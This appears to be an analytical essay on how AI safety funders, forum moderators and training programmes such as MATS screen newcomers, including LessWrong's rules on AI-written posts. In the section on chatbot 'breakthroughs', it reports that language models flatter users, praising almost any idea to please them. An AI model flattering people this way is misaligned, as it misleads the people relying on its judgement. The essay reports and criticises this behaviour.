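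Pat thinks even 0.1% is generous, because Yudkowsky has never written Harry Potter fan fiction, can't name any of the community's awards and hasn't consulted its leading authors. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license", because Pat wants him to have the status of a great author before he tries to become one. Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue after the story had become famous, so the stranger's forecast was accurate.

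Pat then points out that people with bad theories of physics also say they have reasons they can't communicate. Yudkowsky answers that Pat's standard is too demanding to detect whoever will write the most successful story, whether that is Yudkowsky or someone else. He is right that a test everyone fails can't separate winners from losers, but some people do pass Pat's test. Pat would give a respected fan-fiction author a one in ten chance and the novelist Neil Gaiman two in three. Testing those odds would require following hundreds of beginners with big plans, and the essay follows one whose success the author already knew about.

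Fan fiction is also an unusually easy case. The website publishes anyone, and readers can tell within a chapter whether they are enjoying a story. Yudkowsky's advice that a newcomer can ignore the competitors' status and "just look at the quality of the work" is therefore practical for Harry Potter stories. The younger Yudkowsky says alignment is harder, because a theory has to satisfy many strict requirements at once. His argument is a good reply to people who tell a beginner not to try, but a weaker one when the beginner wants two hours of an expert's time.

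Another character, Maude, makes a mistake that real funders could make. She argues that alignment can't be important because grantmakers would be funding it if it were. When Yudkowsky objects, she supposes that they studied the question and decided against it, and he asks where their analyses are. Maude reasons about a whole subject the way a cautious second funder reasons about a single applicant. In both cases, a lack of funding is evidence only if somebody has evaluated the subject or the applicant.

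The essay is a supplement to Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which is about when a person can reasonably claim to know better than the experts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had not always agreed with Yudkowsky, praised the book warmly in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky* and called its insights into failing bureaucracies "gold". Aaronson, an academic, judged an uncredentialed author by what he wrote, but Yudkowsky was already well known and had no trouble getting him to read the book.

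### Random errors and errors that fall on one group

In the worked example, the screen rejects one good submission in five, but the consequences depend on which one. If it was rejected because the screener was tired, the author can try elsewhere. A good submission with an 80% chance of passing each of two independent screens has a 96% chance of passing at least one. Random errors mostly cause delay, and a field with several funders can tolerate quite a lot of them.

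If the screen always rejects good work from people with no contacts, it still loses one in five, but applying again doesn't help because every funder that uses the same signs will reject the author. The error is also hard to notice, because a funder who never backs such people never sees one succeed, and may take this as proof that the screen works.

Evaluators who resemble each other are more likely to make the same mistakes. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker named four colleagues to show that the organisation hires people with little experience. A commenter replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. People with similar educations may find the same things unfamiliar, though this doesn't show that the four judge badly.

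Rejecting prose that sounds like AI, for example, could wrongly exclude more work from researchers outside English-speaking settings. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, examined 21.36 million abstracts and found that the recent change in scientific prose was stronger among these researchers. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43% to 89% after they began using AI, depending on the preprint server, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Many researchers outside English-speaking settings probably use AI to overcome a language barrier unrelated to the quality of their ideas, and a rule against AI style would restore that barrier.

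The rule might also reject plenty of sound work. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) covers 69,209 health informatics articles and concludes that AI assistance isn't simply a marker of lower quality. This seems to contradict the reversal that Kusumegi and colleagues found, but the preprints they studied included work that never reached a journal, whereas the health articles had all been published in one. AI-assisted papers could easily be worse on average when submitted and about as good as the others once reviewers have rejected the weakest.

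Rereading a random sample of the rejected submissions would rarely find a mistake. In the example, only one of the 946 rejects is good. Reading 50 of them would take the expert another 100 hours, almost doubling the work, and would have about a 5% chance of finding it. A funder would do better to guess which group the screen is unfair to and reread that group's submissions. If 40 of the rejects came from people with finished results but no contacts, the expert could read all 40 in 80 hours.

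### Judging the content itself

Many LessWrong users would say that readers should ignore credentials and format and work out whether the claims are true. In one exchange about AI risk, a user argued that people should trust those with academic qualifications or industry experience. Another replied that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell both have excellent credentials and flatly disagree about the danger, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. Someone can also finish a doctorate in machine learning without studying the risks of AGI.

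The first user answered that few people have time to assess someone's reasoning from scratch, and nobody can do it every time. The second user then accepted credentials as a rule of thumb for readers who lack the time, skill or motivation to judge for themselves. Their remaining disagreement was mainly about how often readers are in that position. Casual readers usually are, but grantmakers have less of an excuse for relying on credentials because assessing the work is their job.

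How hard it is to judge content depends on the subject. A commenter on *The median researcher problem* pointed out that average engineers can recognise better engineers, because everyone can see whether the machine flies or crashes. Judging is harder in fields where only someone who can do good research can recognise it. Another commenter recalled how Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton revived interest in neural networks, which most researchers then thought outdated, by entering a program in the ImageNet image-recognition competition. The result persuaded people whom the idea alone had not convinced.

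Readers can test some alignment work quickly. An author who claims to have found a flaw in a model's safety training can supply the prompts, and a stranger can try them in minutes. This is why readers ask unknown authors for a smaller contribution first. Theoretical work is different, because a paper's mathematics can be correct and still have nothing to do with real AI systems. Open Philanthropy doubted its own assessment of MIRI's research even with outside reviews.

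The case for screening is stronger when experts can't be sure even after a full reading. Suppose the expert in the example recognises four in five good submissions and wrongly approves 5% of the weak ones. If the expert reads all 1,000, they will approve about 4 good submissions and 50 weak ones. If they read only the 54 that passed the original screen, they will approve about 3 good submissions and 2 or 3 weak ones. Screening first works only if the expert and the screen make different mistakes. An expert who has seen the author's CV may simply repeat the screener's judgement, so the funder should remove the author's name before the full reading.

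AI may change these calculations again by reducing the time it takes to read submissions. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could check claims, find inconsistencies in methods and perhaps assess how new a paper is. If such a tool cut the expert's time per submission from two hours to 15 minutes, the expert could read all 402 polished submissions in about 100 hours, less time than the original screen required, and the funder would not need the reputation test. The tool would save the most time on proofs and experiments. If a theory's relevance is in dispute, the tool could check every step, but the expert would still have to decide whether the theory describes any AI that people are likely to build.

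## What the forums accept and reject

Every morning, LessWrong's moderators face much the same problem as the funder with 1,000 submissions. They publish the posts they reject, which funders rarely do, so outsiders can read them.

### A first post on LessWrong

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong, but a newcomer's first post or comment stays hidden until a moderator approves it. Most users can then publish without further review, although moderators continue to check a few users. The site's instructions compare a first post to a job application.

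Moderators can't spend long on each applicant. Raemon, a moderator, wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that the team usually has about 30 users to process each morning, and fairly often 60. Raemon felt that they reject more than half, and probably more than three quarters, as "LLM slop", meaning careless text from a large language model. A table by another moderator, RobertM, put the average nearer 8, up from less than 1 in the past, but left out comments, which came to another 80 in a month. Raemon thought the morning queue might also look longer than it should because the team puts off an annoying task, so submissions pile up.

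Moderators attach standard reasons to the posts they reject. In one notice they recommend "something short and to the point" that focuses on the author's strongest argument, and add that this is "fairly different from common academic norms". They say they receive many essays and papers about AI every day, most of which don't argue clearly, and don't have time to review them all thoroughly. They look for good reasoning and for a new point, new evidence or a contribution to an earlier discussion. In 2023 a moderator similarly suggested that new authors open with about three sentences explaining whom the post is for and what its main point is.

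The notice doesn't ask for a degree or a conference paper, which counts against one part of the outsiders' complaint. A long academic paper is probably a worse first submission than a page of plain argument. Newcomers need to know what the site's users have already discussed, and moderators suggest introductory reading to those who don't. That favours people who have spent time on LessWrong, but the reading is free and requires no contacts. The site's lead moderator wrote *New User's Guide to LessWrong* for the growing number of people who were finding the site, explaining that LessWrong tries to keep a culture uncommon among web forums.

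In 2023, the LessWrong team proposed a public list of rejected posts so that people could inspect its decisions. Entries from 2024 on the site's moderation page include a "Quantum Web Hypothesis" that its author had spent two years developing with AI, a question about which books to take to a desert island, and a message from someone whose AI companions had sent them to the site. Few readers would miss these, but another entry, which asked whether people would use a new job board for AI safety, sounds more useful. Someone with the right expertise could reread a sample of the list to look for posts that were wrongly rejected.

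Readers' votes decide how much attention a published post gets and how much karma its author earns, and votes from established users carry more weight. In 2023 a moderator suggested limiting users by default to one comment a day and one post a week until they had received some upvotes. The EA Forum also automatically limits users who have low karma or whose recent writing many people have downvoted. Sarah Cheng, a member of its staff, said the team had noticed more new users posting a lot of poor AI-generated text. A user called Jason worried that such limits could come close to banning people with unpopular views, and that a minority could cause this by using its strongest votes.

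Academics can run into these limits too. A doctoral student who studied AI alignment said that LessWrong's limits and downvotes from senior users had effectively pushed them out of discussions there and on the Alignment Forum.

### Joining the Alignment Forum

Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. Only Alignment Forum members can post to the forum directly, but members and moderators can promote other people's LessWrong posts and comments to it.

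In 2021 a different doctoral student complained about this system in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The student worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and had applied for membership twice in 2020 without a reply. The student applied a third time, explaining that they were writing a review of 70 interpretability papers with Owen Shen, who was already a member, and again got no reply.

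Shen knew a moderator and asked on the student's behalf. The student learned only then, about six months after first applying, that the main way to become a member was to post on LessWrong and wait for the team to notice. Shen posted the review on the Alignment Forum in April 2021. The student was a coauthor but couldn't reply to comments there. When Shen asked whether the review had changed the moderators' minds, one of them refused to make the student a member, then said that nobody was responsible for such decisions.

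The student thought the secrecy would harm the field's reputation. Candidates for professorships still avoided long-term AI safety in job talks, and other AI researchers would take the subject even less seriously if they learned that its main forum was closed to them. The student also didn't want the review to appear only on LessWrong, because academics would see the site as a rationality forum.

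The head of the team that runs both sites apologised and explained that the team doesn't answer applications. It invites new members on its own initiative and consults the applications when it does. Members are more like curators than authors, because each can promote anybody's work, and most people with posts on the Alignment Forum aren't members. The student couldn't reply to comments because of a bug, which the moderator promised to fix that night.

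The moderator defended the closed membership itself. When the team was planning the forum, almost every researcher it consulted refused to take part in an open one, because they expected the discussion to be poor. Earlier alignment forums had failed because too few people visited them, so the team built this one on top of a site that many researchers already read. The team also considered trial memberships, but nearly everyone who had used such systems elsewhere disliked them.

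The moderator and the student disagreed about whether the forums or academia were more open. The moderator pointed out that journals seldom let readers comment, whereas anyone can comment on LessWrong and get a reply, and said that joining the Alignment Forum was more like joining a conference committee than submitting a paper. The student answered that anybody can submit a paper and hope for acceptance, while an author on LessWrong could only wait and hope for promotion. The student had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get this review onto the forum.

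The moderator's comparison is fair for someone who mainly wants a conversation, but the student's is better for someone who wants a decision, since a journal at least tells authors when it rejects their papers. The moderator then offered that authors whose posts had not reached the Alignment Forum after a day could message the team and get an answer within 24 hours. Only one or two people a month were asking, and the team could handle ten times as many, but explaining every refusal would take two or three full-time staff.

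The student also asked whether their record was good enough for membership. The moderator said the team had considered this and decided it wasn't, although the review was "great". The student would need more highly relevant papers or "really great references". But the moderator admitted knowing little about recent interpretability research, suspected a blind spot, and could imagine feeling "really silly" about the decision later.

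Gatekeepers rarely admit so frankly that they may have wrongly rejected someone. The student had academic credentials, relevant work and a friend on the inside, but was still rejected because the people in charge didn't yet trust the student's judgement. This fits the academics' complaint better than the outsiders'. But the review reached the Alignment Forum, so the student mainly lost time and the chance to answer its readers.

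### Early rules on AI-written text

LessWrong's moderators were using stock messages for newcomers by April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. In one, they say that AI text is generally not good enough for the site and that they particularly don't want it from new users. They also reject text when they can't easily tell that a person wrote it.

In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* (2024), the writer Gwern Branwen suggested that anyone could post AI text, but only as a labelled sample of what a model produces or after a human had improved it. LessWrong adopted a similar rule in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025). Established users could write with AI help if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. They were to spend at least one minute per 50 words. First-time writers couldn't use any AI text.

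At one minute per 50 words, a 2,000-word essay takes at least 40 minutes to edit. This restores some of the effort that once made a well-written essay a useful sign of its author's ability, although moderators can't check how long the editing took. Raemon, commenting under *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, argued that moderators had to be able to sustain the rule. AI lets large numbers of people submit work without checking whether it is true or relevant, and moderators have to deal with all of it.

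The 2025 policy also covers AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own. An agent normally needs a human coauthor who vouches for the work, but it may post alone if it has little-known information and good reason to believe that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

In the comments, a moderator was confident that many new submissions were AI-generated but said they had become much harder to recognise in the past month or two. The moderator expected that within months the team would no longer be able to recognise them.

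### Advice to people with a chatbot's breakthrough

At Raemon's request, a LessWrong user wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025) for newcomers who believed that they and a chatbot had discovered something together. Typical signs of this belief include a chatbot that chooses its own name, often "Nova", and a new framework for alignment that involves evolution or recursion. Sometimes the chatbot has recommended posting on LessWrong.

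According to the post, learning to predict text makes a language model very good at inferring what kind of person wrote a passage, and training on people's ratings then rewards it for pleasing them. When a user asks leading questions about consciousness or a great discovery, the model picks up what the user hopes to hear and plays along, so its praise is little evidence of the idea's quality. The author found that models praise almost any idea that rates above three out of ten for coherence. Asking for brutal honesty doesn't help, because the model then criticises everything.

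As a result, a paper written with such a model reads much the same whether the idea is valuable or worthless. Readers who have seen dozens of worthless ones stop reading when they recognise the style, and adding a note that this paper is different won't persuade them. The author recommends writing the idea again without AI help, starting with just a few sentences, and showing it to other people. Broken English from a non-native speaker would probably put LessWrong readers off less than AI prose.

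The LessWrong user eggsyntax (2025), in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, addressed people with scientific theories. Common signs are long conversations with one chatbot, invented terminology, words such as "fractal" and "quantum", and no earlier peer-reviewed research in the area. The post offers three tests, to be taken in order:

1. Give the work to a leading model that has no record of earlier conversations, without revealing who wrote it. Use a prompt that asks for a careful critique and for the probability that the author has been fooled. Decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer.
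2. Turn the idea into a specific, measurable prediction, publish the prediction before gathering any data, and then run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, link to the results of the first two tests, and politely ask people for feedback.

The first test seems to conflict with the other post's warning that better prompts probably won't make a chatbot a reliable judge. eggsyntax had some evidence for the test from trying the prompt on several cases. But Google's Gemini flattered authors even with this prompt, and eggsyntax planned to stop recommending it. How well the test works therefore depends on the model, and recommendations from 2025 may not hold for later models.

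Charlie Steiner, a commenter, thought the second test was the weakest part. Steiner argued that scientists also do good work by observing, building equipment or explaining existing results, and that newcomers might feel eggsyntax was using an artificial standard to shut them out. Steiner would ask whether newcomers know the current state of their field and have done the hard work of making their idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax largely agreed but worried that people fooled by a chatbot would treat any exception as a reason not to need a testable prediction.

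Steiner is right about science in general, but also accepted that passing this kind of test gets sceptics to pay attention without much effort on their part. That is valuable to someone with no reputation. The test is least useful for the theoretical parts of alignment, where even established researchers often can't run a decisive experiment.

The advice can also discourage people with sensible ideas. The writer with the cybernetics theory recognised many of the signs, felt "crushed and humiliated", and later warned that some such people might give up. eggsyntax had tried to prevent this by adding that an idea shouldn't be dismissed just because AI was involved, since its validity depends on its content.

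### The 2026 rules

In March 2026 LessWrong replaced its LLM policy with the one in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. The moderators admitted that forbidding AI style had amounted to a ban on AI text. They said they had enforced it "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users", so established users could post prose that would have been rejected from a newcomer. They called this bad and blamed the way they had set up their moderation system.

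Under the new rules, authors must put AI text in a labelled block that shows which model produced it. This includes text that a person wrote and an AI substantially revised, and AI text that a person edited. Code and text with only light AI editing don't need a label. An author can also use AI to find facts and arguments, then write about them without a label.

Software already rejected newcomers' posts if they looked too much like AI text. The moderators now extended it to established users and planned to make it stricter. The software ignores the labelled blocks, but a newcomer whose first post consists mostly of such blocks will probably still fail the moderators' review.

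The moderators justified the rules partly by comparing unmarked AI text to plagiarism. A reader who asks why an author is so confident about a claim should not find out that the author didn't write the sentence and isn't confident. This argument is about what the author believes, so it would apply even if AI wrote better than people.

Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, objected that the rules seemed to cover several of his most popular posts. He often dictates a draft, has Gemini rewrite it in his style using samples of his earlier work, and edits the result. He thought an AI label would make readers assume the post was slop. Moderators replied that his posts were fine. They regarded tidying up dictation as a different use of AI, and their detector had scored the posts he listed at zero. Another user writing a long series in a similar way had the same worry.

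One reader suspected that there was a different rule for Nanda because he had already shown that his work was good. The detector's score is evidence against this, since a stranger with the same score would also have passed the automatic check. But an unknown author's post still has to get past a moderator, and Nanda could get several moderators to explain the rules to him in one discussion. Moderators did offer to check heavily edited posts for anyone who asked before publishing. They didn't trust authors to judge for themselves whether they stood behind AI-edited text, because even users with high karma too often got this wrong.

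A dissenting LessWrong moderator wanted to discourage AI writing more strongly, and thought it was a mistake for over 75% of the site's users to rely on it much. They would mainly trust people who had written several posts with more than 100 karma, or who obviously could. Such a rule would make karma a credential, although a newcomer could still qualify by showing enough skill.

Detectors also make mistakes. A newcomer who signed as Richard read the moderators' notes on rejected posts to learn LessWrong's standards, and was surprised by how many cited AI. In *A Letter to the Editor*, he reported that two commercial detectors had given three papers he wrote himself a 55% to 70% chance of being AI-generated. He thought this was because of his formal style and fondness for dashes. He feared that LessWrong would lose some of its best writers because detectors flag the structured prose the site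 values.

Richard tested other detectors, so his results don't show how often LessWrong's is wrong. If people had written all 507 posts that LessWrong accepted in February 2026, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human work would have rejected about five of them. One that wrongly flags 10%, a rate Richard said independent studies often find, would have rejected about 50.

### Twelve rejections or hundreds

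Shortly before the new rules came in, a critic and a moderator argued about them on Raemon's page. The critic thought that people who produce good alignment research with AI should not also have to persuade readers to look past a label, since they may be bad at persuasion and may not be well known on LessWrong. The moderator replied that nobody was banning such research. The moderator added that AI had surely done much of the work behind the latest empirical study by Ryan Greenblatt, an established safety researcher, and that this was "totally fine".

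The moderator repeatedly urged the critic to look at the list of rejected posts and consider whether unmarked AI text would improve the site. The critic counted about 12 manual rejections for AI writing in six months, while the site accepted 507 posts in February alone. Manual rejections therefore seemed to affect fewer than 1% of posts. The critic thought it might be worth letting AI posts make up as much as 10% of the site, to learn what people could do with them.

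The figure of 12 understates the problem because it leaves out automatic rejections, which the critic acknowledged were the vast majority. If moderators turn away only half of the 30 users a morning that Raemon described, they reject about 450 a month, close to the number of posts accepted in February. Raemon's estimate is rough and may come from a different period, but it is much closer to the amount moderators have to sort.

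The critic suggested changing how AI-assisted work is sorted, not ending the sorting. One proposal was to keep the detector but drop the disclosure requirement, so that an honest author whose AI-assisted work was good enough to pass would not need a label. The critic wrote this part in a simple cipher to make it harder for weaker AI models to read. Other ideas were to let authors give up karma to use a separate category, or to give users with at least 100 karma a kind of credit that they would lose by posting slop. These two ideas would do little for newcomers, who have no karma.

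Neither the critic nor the moderator settled whether any of the rejected posts were good, which would require reading them. The critic counted the reasons given for rejection, and the moderator appealed to the general impression the list makes.

The moderator also argued that the critic's approach would be very costly at a time when models couldn't produce automated alignment research. In a footnote, the moderator said they thought models couldn't do this at all, but were certain only that models couldn't do it so cheaply that an expert's time checking the result would become the main expense. The moderator wrote this in about March 2026, so it may no longer hold. An AI-written paper on detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training was already a partial counterexample, since it had been accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for AI-written research. But Trehan, whose *Why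 LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) reports on the four autonomous research attempts behind that paper, didn't regard the models as scientists.

The moderator also thought it more than 80% likely that useful automated alignment research would come first from AI companies. If so, LessWrong would lose little by making an unknown author's AI-written work harder to notice. The critic replied that the automated papers appearing online were coming from academics. If companies do get there first, it will be partly because they have models and computing power that independent researchers don't.

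### Labels on the EA Forum

The EA Forum publishes many posts that LessWrong would reject. It labels AI-generated posts using Pangram, a commercial detector, and lets readers decide what to do with them. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* (2026), a daily reader described seeing 15 to 20 new posts a day, many of them long, vague and by brand-new users. The reader wanted to give real newcomers a chance but was wasting time on text with no human thought behind it, and asked the Forum to delete such posts or at least show the label in the list of titles so that people could skip them.

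One commenter added that a long post still takes as long to read as it used to, but it is no longer evidence that someone thought the idea was worth the effort of writing up.

Another user, who had identified with the community for at least six years, found this attitude prejudiced. The user skimmed some of the posts listed in the complaint and thought they had reasonable points, such as a proposal for getting help to vulnerable widows. The user worked more than 60 hours a week, wrote slowly, and often had to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and not sharing it at all. The complaint's popularity had made them less willing to post.

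The karma system shields readers who only see popular posts, because a post that nobody upvotes will reach few readers. Some people thought this was enough, but it doesn't help the people who look through new posts, and an unknown author depends on them for a first upvote.

The head of the team that runs the Forum didn't want a general ban, because some people use AI well. For example, two authors dictated their detailed thoughts on animal welfare technology to a language model, which turned them into a good post that they might not otherwise have written. The team sometimes moves poor posts off the front page, but decides case by case.

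A newcomer with very little karma thanked the defender of AI-assisted posts for giving newcomers a chance. The person who had complained replied that the Forum needed stricter rules for exactly that reason, since AI posts were drowning out the newcomers worth reading.

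## Who receives grants and places on training programmes

Grants and paid training places probably affect who stays in the field more than LessWrong karma does. A researcher who is refused funding may have to find another job, whereas a writer rejected by LessWrong can publish elsewhere for free.

### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder. Oliver Habryka estimated in 2024 that it spent roughly $50 million a year on technical AI safety, and a lot more on training and policy, in a field worth about $400 million a year. Habryka runs LessWrong and had been a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a much smaller grantmaker. In 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in a single call for technical research.

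Some of Open Philanthropy's money reaches researchers through other grantmakers. It supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, according to the fund's report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023). A researcher Open Philanthropy had turned down could apply to this smaller fund and get a decision from different people, though much of the money still came from Open Philanthropy. The fund began to distance itself from Open Philanthropy in August 2023.

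The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes most of its recommendations with exact sums. It advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, using a method called the S-Process. Evaluators estimate how much good each extra sum given to an applicant would do, Tallinn decides how far to trust each evaluator, and software calculates the grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 entries totalling $34.33 million. The ten largest account for 38% of the total, and the median entry is about $240,000.

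Very little of the money goes directly to universities or individuals. Cornell, Oxford and Toronto together receive 1.7%. Three researchers, John Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor, receive 2%, each paid through a charity. These shares are slightly too low because they exclude a collaboration with a centre at Berkeley and a programme named after one researcher, both managed by nonprofits. Including them would bring universities to about 2% and individuals to nearly 4%.

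This may not support the academics' complaint, because the list doesn't show who applied. Universities did about as well as everyone else if they asked for 2% of the money, but very badly if they asked for 20%.

Two of the six evaluators in the round's main group, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, one of the three largest recipients, with $1.6 million. Only $46,000 of that came from the main group's recommendations. Nearly all the rest came from a smaller group focused on freedom, and most of the total is a promise to match other people's donations. Three of the twelve evaluators stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't check their ties to recipients.

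AI companies also fund outside research through the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who share more than $5 million. Four are universities, the others are nonprofits and companies, and none is an individual. Universities did much better here than in Tallinn's round, perhaps because the calls covered specific topics such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, where academics already had relevant projects.

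### Small grants to individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund was often the obvious place to apply for someone without an organisation. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, the fund wrote that it had made more small grants in the year to March 2023 than any similar funder it knew of. Between 2017 and 2026 it made over 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it. The average grant was about $43,000, less than a fifth of the median entry on Tallinn's list.

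The Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate varied a lot. In April 2019 the fund accepted 13 of 91 applications, or 14% (abergal, 2021, *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now*). From January 2022 to April 2023 it accepted 37%. Over the next 11 months it accepted 159 of 825, or 19%, and rejected 153 of the others without a full evaluation (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*).

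The last fall came when the fund had less money and raised its standard, after the collapse in late 2022 of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to such causes. Applications rose too little to explain the fall, from 69 a month in 2022 to about 75 a month in those 11 months. Bergal and colleagues estimated that 28% of the fund's earlier 2022 grants would have failed the new standard, so some people rejected in 2023 would have got a grant for the same proposal a year earlier.

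The Long-Term Future Fund assigned each application to one manager, who scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the application passed if the average was high enough. The threshold was once between 2 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. The fund also tended to favour a grant when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral, because it expected the most valuable projects to divide opinion. Averaging helps such projects a little, since scores of 5, 2 and 2 average 3, which is above the 2.9 threshold.

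Some of the fund's explanations show managers funding research whose direction they disagreed with. Habryka recommended $220,000 for Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, despite disagreeing strongly with his approach. Turner's work had produced more insight than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought it especially important to reward work that showed him he was partly wrong. Critics of gatekeeping would predict the opposite, although Turner was already known to the fund from several earlier grants.

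In another case, Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work on alignment. He had engaged relatively little with its central theory, which he found dense and which nobody had managed to explain to him simply. He relied on positive references and on Kosoy's contributions to other online discussions. He may well have been right, but an outsider with an equally dense theory would have had no references.

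The fund also paid people with short track records. It gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent computing power for a first technical project, which became a published paper and benchmark. It supported Logan Smith for two years at $40,000 every six months. Smith's team published a method for finding interpretable features inside language models, much like work Anthropic published to great excitement. Linchuan Zhang, who wrote the fund's account, believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers. A senior figure in technical safety strongly objected that Anthropic's version was far more valuable, because only it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang admitted lacking the expertise to settle this.

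The fund's managers disagreed about academic format. The fund spent $40,000 to have outside writers help turn LessWrong research on steering a model by changing its internal activity into two academic papers. Zhang and colleagues hoped that academic criticism would make alignment research more rigorous and that papers would interest mainstream researchers. Both papers appeared as preprints, but as far as Zhang knew, neither had appeared at a conference or in a journal by the time of the report. Habryka deeply regretted the formal presentation of some of Turner's earlier work because it had led readers to overestimate how much the results proved. He had often seen the same problem in academic papers written partly to make the field look legitimate.

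Asya Bergal, the fund's departing chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that it had grown from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023 and had not stayed fast or reliable. The median reply took 29 days over the most recent period, but the average across all applications was 54 days, so some people waited far longer. A two-month wait is harder for an applicant living on savings than for one with a salary.

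### Why the fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. Its head, Caleb Parikh, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that few others had made grants in AI safety when the fund began, but several funders now ran large programmes. He added that he and his colleagues had other work they thought more valuable.

Parikh also said that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund, faced more legal risk from grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy than from ordinary grants to charities. Many of the grants he most wanted to make were of the riskier kinds. They took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he noticed that he had begun to limit what he would consider. He thought the Centre's caution was reasonable but didn't want to keep working under it.

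A funder can think highly of an independent researcher and still prefer to pay an organisation, because the paperwork is easier. This may be one reason why the three individuals on Tallinn's list receive their money through charities.

Parikh also worried that full-time grantmakers spend too little time doing research or building organisations to understand any area deeply, unless they already have years of experience in it. He argued that without this understanding, they struggle to become confident in promising ideas that others overlook or consider "low status". His fund had tried to avoid this by relying on people who spent most of their time on the work itself and made grants on the side. But part-time managers are busy, which probably contributed to the slow replies.

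EA Funds has taken the opposite approach with its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Lowe Lundin runs it full time, and EA Funds is hiring a second full-time grantmaker. Lundin previously led AI grantmaking at another foundation and worked on AI in venture capital. EA Funds says it is always open to applications and typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000 to individuals, new organisations and new projects. It argues that much early-stage funding starts from a funder's own view of what should exist, whereas an open fund finds projects that "nobody thought to ask for".

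Parikh advises the new fund, which started with about $1 million from the old one. That would pay for about 23 grants at the old fund's average grant of $43,000. The old fund accepted 159 applications in 11 months, so the new one must raise far more to replace it. Up to three quarters of the old fund's remaining money, about $2.8 million, goes to existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka started. One reader warned that many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

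EA Funds promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026, but none seems to have come out by early December. Giving What We Can, which assesses charitable funds, relied on the old fund after evaluating it in 2023 but doesn't extend that judgement to its successor. Nobody yet knows whether full-time staff will be slower to back unusual ideas than Parikh's part-time managers were.

### Open calls and nominations

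Funders differ widely in how much a stranger must do before they consider an application. The Long-Term Future Fund took applications at any time and required no introduction. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical research began with a 300-word expression of interest, which an unknown applicant could write in an evening. Only applicants who passed that stage had to write a full proposal.

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund guaranteed a full evaluation only to applicants who had already been approved for a speculation grant, a smaller sum available before the main decision. This requirement favours applicants who can quickly interest one of the people authorised to approve such grants.

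FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record for its grants. In *Grantmaking* it gives "limited evaluation capacity" as the reason and says it plans to open public calls. Open Philanthropy funded the programme with a $12 million grant.

A nomination rule saves the funder almost all the work of screening, because the nominators have already done it without reading any applications. But nobody can tell how many good people were missed, since those without a nominator are never recorded as rejected. The four recipients FAR.AI lists all work at universities, in California, Maryland and Zurich, so the rule hasn't kept academics out. It does exclude professors with no contacts, which fits the academics' complaint.

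### Getting into MATS

MATS currently gives each participant a mentor, a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing and free housing. It says it accepts about 4–7% of applicants, compared with a third in summer 2022. Mentors also compete for places. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers wanted to mentor a total of 223 participants, but MATS expected to accept only 80. MATS staff choose advisers, the advisers help choose mentors, and the mentors choose participants. MATS keeps the advisers' names private.

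Applicants don't need a doctorate to join the MATS training programme. According to MATS, 10% of participants in its winter 2023–24 cohort had one, and nearly half were still studying for a degree. MATS tells applicants that blog posts and open-source projects count as evidence of ability alongside publications, but it also recommends "credible references".

For the cohort that begins in January 2027, MATS asked applicants for their background, written answers and two referees, and gave them a 20-minute reasoning test. In the empirical track, which is for experimental research, those who passed this stage took tests of research judgement and technical skill, including a coding assessment of three to five hours. Mentors then reviewed applications, often with interviews and further tests, and ranked the people they wanted. Software matched these rankings with the applicants' own.

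An unsigned analysis from May 2026, apparently by someone at MATS, details how the programme selected its summer 2026 cohort. About 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers, or roughly one in 18. A language model did the first screening, then scored the remaining applications against fixed criteria. On the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 applicants went on to the mentors.

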